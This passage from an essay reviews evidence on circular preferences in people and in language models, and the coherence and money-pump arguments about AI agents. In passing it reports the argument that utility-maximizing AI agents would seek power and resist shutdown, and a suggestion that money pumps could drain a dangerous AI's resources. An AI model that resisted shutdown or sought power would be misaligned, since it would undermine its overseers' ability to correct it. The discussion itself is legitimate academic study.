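The psychologist Michael Birnbaum also objects to tests that use only the proportion of choices for each pair. He analyzes whole patterns of responses and estimates error rates from how often people answer the same question differently. For example, someone who errs 10% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time. Birnbaum's *Testing Transitivity* (2021) also casts doubt on Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that repeated choices are independent draws from a fixed mixture. For 21 of 22 participants,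 choices changed more between sessions that were further apart, and the trend was significant for all but seven people. This suggests that many people's preferences drift, and pooling choices from different weeks can then make transitive preferences look circular.

Much better evidence for real circles comes from Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. They started from a puzzle about three portfolios. A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A five times out of nine. A broker who earns a bonus only for picking the better of two portfolios should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna used the puzzle only as a guide to designing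 lotteries and paid their subjects no such bonus, so their evidence avoids the objection that the broker really wants the bonus, and that A offers a different chance of it against B than against C.

They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick ten sets of three lotteries, plus a control set, and offered every pair twice. Each student played one chosen lottery for real money. The most striking set was this one:

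- X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
- Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

The most common pattern was to prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Counting circles in both directions, 119 of 200 patterns for this set were circular. Over all ten sets the share was 26.5%, close to what coin tosses would produce, so the repeated patterns are better evidence than the total. Students repeated all three of their choices in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those repeated patterns were circular. Coin tosses would have produced only about 31 repeated circular patterns.

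For the set above, 31 students repeated their pattern exactly, and 26 of those patterns were circular. Random error can't easily explain this, because if people err less than half the time on each pair, repeated transitive patterns should be at least as common as repeated circles. A mixture of rankings doesn't explain it either. Someone who draws a new ranking for every choice, as the professor in effect does, will produce a given circle at most 8 times in 27, and twice running less than 9% of the time.

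Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries together. Anyone who puts Y first should also choose Y over Z when only those two are on offer. Yet the students ranked Y first 48.5% of the time and chose it over Z only 35.5% of the time. So people's preferences between two options depend partly on what else is available. The students had no trouble choosing among all three lotteries and often picked the safe one, whereas the reconstructed net does nothing when all three options arrive together.

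These results show that some people have repeatable circular preferences, but not that most preferences are circular. Butler and Pogrebna had tried the most striking set in a pilot, where 19 of 27 people made circular choices. When they swapped the lowest payoffs of X and Z and raised Z's top prize to £30, circular patterns fell from 119 to 42 out of 200. In the control set, 52 students repeated their pattern, and only one of the 52 patterns was circular. The same people can therefore be transitive about some options and circular about others.

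### Is there a common scale in the brain?

The experiments on people do not test McCulloch's explanation. He thought circular preferences came from separate drives that inhibit one another, but May, Tversky, and Butler and Pogrebna produced them with options that differed on several attributes. A brain could compare such options without a separate circuit for each one.

Neuroscientists have looked for a common scale of value in the brain itself. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued from brain-imaging studies that the brain has a "common currency" for choice. Activity in one region, low in the front of the brain, seems to track how much a person values rewards as different as food and money. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed such claims in 2021. They argued that the evidence does not establish that the brain computes economic values at all, and that the brain could instead learn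 directly which actions to take.

If Levy and Glimcher are right, McCulloch was wrong to say that different ends have no common measure. But circular preferences could still occur. A common scale guarantees transitivity only if each option keeps the same value whatever it is compared with, and if the person always chooses the option with the higher value. If X is worth more beside Z than beside Y, preferences can be circular even though the brain compares the options on a common scale. Butler and Pogrebna's rankings suggest that context can matter in this way.

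Hayden and Niv's view would not make circular preferences likely either, since an agent can have a utility function without computing any values. A brain that had simply learned to choose food over water and water over shelter might also have learned to choose food over shelter.

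## Coherence arguments about AI agents, up to 2026

A circuit can have circular preferences, and some people do have them, but this does not settle whether a highly capable agent would keep them. McCulloch addressed that question in one sentence of his paper on ethical robots, published in 1956, where he saw "no reason to expect" a hierarchy to have greater survival value than a heterarchy, or the reverse.

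Many AI safety researchers have argued the opposite. They think that an agent without a utility function will lose things it wants, so capable agents will behave as if they had one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set out this coherence argument in order to attack it:

1. Unless an agent's choices fit the maximization of expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.)
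2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So their choices will fit the maximization of expected utility.

People who make the coherence argument usually add that utility-maximizing agents will tend to seek power and resist being shut down. Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro and doesn't mention McCulloch in his main text. McCulloch's work shares a subject with this debate but has no documented influence on it.

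### A money pump for six neurons

The usual support for the first premise is the money pump. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described one in 1955. In their example, Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He will give up $500 to be one rank higher, but he won't give up $1,000 to be a full professor instead of an assistant. His preferences therefore form a cycle, and a department head who knows this can keep charging him small sums to switch.

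The same trick works on an agent with McCulloch's net. Suppose it starts with A:

| Trade | Reason for accepting | Agent now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and a penny for C | prefers C to A | C | 1 cent |
| C and a penny for B | prefers B to C | B | 2 cents |
| B and a penny for A | prefers A to B | A | 3 cents |

The agent has A again but is three pennies poorer, and after 100 rounds it will have lost $3. This can't happen to an agent that maximizes a utility function covering both goods and money, because it accepts only trades that raise its utility, and three such trades can't leave it with A and less money.

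For a money pump to harm an agent, the agent must want money for something, but not enough to refuse any of the trades. McCulloch's net doesn't meet this condition because none of its neurons register money. It would trade at any price, but it wouldn't lose anything it valued.

### What the theorems establish

Thornley argues that the first premise is false as a claim about theorems. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't cover what happens to an agent that violates their axioms. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

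That leaves money pumps, which rest on their own assumptions. Thornley finds them weakest on completeness. The person who couldn't rank the violinist's life against the surgeon's, with or without the extra ten dollars, might swap the better-paid surgeon's job for the violinist's, and then swap that for the worse-paid surgeon's job. Together, the swaps are a dominated strategy, but the person's preferences didn't require either one.

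The person can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse, by their own preferences, than one they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness. If the agent knows what trades are coming and can reason backward from the last one, the policy also never requires it to act against its preferences. So an agent can avoid dominated strategies without a utility function.

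The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't cover McCulloch's agent. Suppose the agent has swapped A for C and is then offered B. The policy forbids it to take B, because it has turned down A, which it prefers to B. That stops the pump after one penny, but only by making the agent act against its preference for B over C. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) also threatens McCulloch's agent more than the undecided violinist. Its pumps for transitivity assume completeness, as Thornley notes, and McCulloch's agent satisfies that assumption because it has a strict preference between every two of its options.

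In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell defend a version of the coherence argument against Thornley's criticism. They argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. Suppose an agent wants both speed and safety, has no exchange rate between them, and refuses any trade that reduces either. It will receive one of two equally likely offers. One would add 3 units of speed and subtract 1 of safety, and the other would do the reverse. If the agent commits in advance to accepting whichever offer comes, it gains an average of 1 unit of each. But an agent that makes enough commitments like this behaves as if it had an exchange rate.

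Sami Petersen replied the same year with a formal rule for choosing under incomplete preferences, and argued that following it does not, in general, force an agent to complete its preferences. The dispute is unresolved, but neither outcome would support the case for McCulloch's agent.

### Can a circular agent protect itself?

An agent that knows about all three trades in advance can stop the original money pump. It knows that if it held B, it would pay to swap it for A, so accepting B would leave it with A and three pennies poorer. It would rather keep C, so it makes only the first trade, paying one penny for something it prefers to A.

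But foresight exposes it to a different kind of pump, which Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020. Suppose the agent can pay a penny for A now, or wait. If it waits, it can take B or wait again. If it waits again, it can choose between C and A, both free. At the last step it would take C. Since it prefers B to C, it would take B one step earlier. Since it prefers A to B, even at the cost of a penny, it pays for A at the start, although it could have had A for free by waiting twice.

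McCulloch's net has neither memory nor foresight, so any such defense requires more neurons. Without them, the net is safe only if it never meets an exploiter. Most environments do not offer the trades needed for a money pump in the right order and at the right prices, and an agent that rarely meets a pump loses little by being vulnerable to one. But an agent can also waste resources without being exploited. For example, an animal with the version of the net that never settles will keep switching among the three options, and if moving takes energy, it will waste some on every switch.

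In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales concluded that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails in its simple form. One reason to doubt it is that an agent can avoid the losses it is likely to meet without being immune to every conceivable one. Checking every new preference against all the old ones may also take so much computation that immunity isn't worth it.

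In a 2014 model by John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston, an animal that maximizes its long-run rate of food gain can make circular choices, because its current food options are evidence about what it will find next. An option may vanish soon, or a better one may reappear, so the best choice between two foods depends on what their presence implies about the future.

This result supports more than McCulloch claimed, since selection in such an environment favors an animal that chooses circularly over one that always follows a fixed ranking. But the animal in the model maximizes a single quantity, its rate of food gain. Its circular choices serve an end that can be measured on a scale, whereas McCulloch thought circular choices showed that the ends themselves had no scale.

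### Redescribing the options

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit offered another defense in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988). Sometimes the value of an option depends on what the agent rejected to get it. For the broker with the bonus, portfolio A gives a better chance of the bonus against B than against C, so "A rather than B" and "A rather than C" are different options. The broker's preferences among these finer options aren't circular, so the standard money pump doesn't apply.

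McCulloch's rats are harder to defend this way. The food is the same whether the rat gave up a mate or put up with a shock to get it. One could count "food rather than a mate" as a different outcome, but redescribing outcomes like that would remove any circular preference, so transitivity would no longer rule anything out.

Rohin Shah made a similar point about AI in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). A utility function can assign 1 to every complete history of the world in which an agent does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to all other histories. The agent then maximizes utility whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches. McCulloch's agent also maximizes utility if its utility function covers whole histories of trading instead of A, B and C. So we can't predict whether advanced AI will seek power or resist shutdown just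 from the conclusion that it will maximize some utility function. Any prediction requires restricting what the utility function can be about.

Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't guarantee it. An agent that cares about outcomes in the world, and notices that its own choices waste what it cares about, has a reason to change. This seems right, and it is the best answer to McCulloch's claim about survival value, but it applies only to agents that can notice the waste and rewire themselves. It also doesn't determine what they will become. McCulloch's agent can break its circle by reversing any one of its three preferences, which produces the ranking A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B, and avoiding money pumps is no reason to pick one over another.

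### Circles in language models

A large language model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next word. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that choosing in this way leads to circular preferences. Suppose a model's answers about three actions reflect these probabilities:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
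| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to different rankings of A, B and C. The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. If the model always gives the likelier answer, it will choose in a circle, for the same reason as McCulloch's three-person democracy. If it instead picks answers at random according to their probabilities, any uncertainty about the ranking can produce circles, but they won't appear every time.

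This limit depends on how the probabilities are spread, although Goldstein treats it as built into the architecture. If one ranking has more than half the total probability, the likelier answer to every question follows that ranking, so those answers cannot form a circle. The argument also concerns questions asked in separate conversations. Goldstein grants that within a single conversation, the model can consider its earlier answers and stick to them. That weakens his suggestion that humans could use money pumps to strip a dangerous AI of its resources, since an AI working on a long task may have a record of its earlier trades.

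How often models choose in circles therefore has to be measured. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The share of trios that formed a circle fell steeply with scale, to below 1% for the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would give 25%. McCulloch, who thought one circle was enough, might have answered that 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million trios, so even a rate of 0.5% would mean over 100,000 circles. But occasional errors in choosing between nearly equal outcomes would also produce circles at a low rate.

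Mazeika and colleagues showed the models each pair of options in both orders and averaged the results, because models sometimes give the same letter regardless of which option it labels. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" both times when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so they concluded that it was expressing indifference by always answering "A". The example doesn't rule out incomplete preferences. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, an extra dollar should make it choose the money, but they describe only much larger changes.

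Gambles designed to produce circular preferences in people have also rarely done so in language models. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) collected 60,000 choices from ten Llama models, using gambles from Tversky's experiments and a later study. Of 600 statistical comparisons between a transitive model of choice and one that allows circular preferences, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, all in versions tuned to chat or follow instructions.

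Circular preferences are more common when models judge long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reported rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

In these experiments a model's choice doesn't affect what it does next. But in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then started on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had lower rates of circles (correlation −0.67).

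Position bias, the tendency to pick whichever option appears first, or second, accounts for part of this trend. Wang and colleagues randomized the order, so a model that always took the first option would appear to choose at random. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider circular preferences incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the worry is exploitation, because an exploiter can choose the order of the options. But the unfiltered figures don't help identify a heterarchy of values, because a model that always picks the first option may not be responding to the options at all.

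*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the order of presentation can matter. Wasson and colleagues asked five models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Across the five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 60 sets of 21 choices. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there was no sampling error.

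The likelier answers fit a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets and included at least one circle in the other 24. That is far more orderly than chance, since coin tosses would avoid circles in only about one set in 400. The circles would recur if someone repeated the same prompt, but reversing the order of presentation, which has nothing to do with morality, changed the ranking or the circles in 26 of 30 comparisons.

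Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can hide circular preferences. After they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, but for at least three of those four, that ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over orders and wordings, so the low rates they found may be too low.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models choose between every pair of items from lists of 50, using four wordings and both orders of presentation. Even with the wording and order fixed, a single ranking plus random noise could not account for the choices. In one case, when choosing whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

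Their test is stricter than a search for circular preferences. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 90% of the time to pass. A model that does so 60% of the time fails, even though its majority choices are transitive. Chawla and colleagues think the models draw on several rankings, each of them transitive, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. They cite Condorcet, May and Tversky on how circles arise, but not McCulloch. Mixtures did less well in the study by Wasson and colleagues, fitting only 13 of the 60 sets.

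Chawla and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency in answers to factual questions. Some of the rankings they inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in size among 50 American cities, while the main one put it 41st. Confusion about Denver's population is not a conflict of values, so some of the inconsistency in moral choices may be confusion too. Better evidence for a heterarchy would be a circle of values that a model repeats many times, with the options in both orders and under several wordings, and more consistently than any mixture of rankings allows, but none of these studies reports one.

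A low rate of circular preferences also doesn't establish that a model is pursuing anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to models' choices and tested whether the models did better work when the outcome at stake ranked highly. They found no reliable effect across 8,400 paired comparisons. A utility function can summarize what a model chooses when asked without reliably predicting how hard it will work for that choice.
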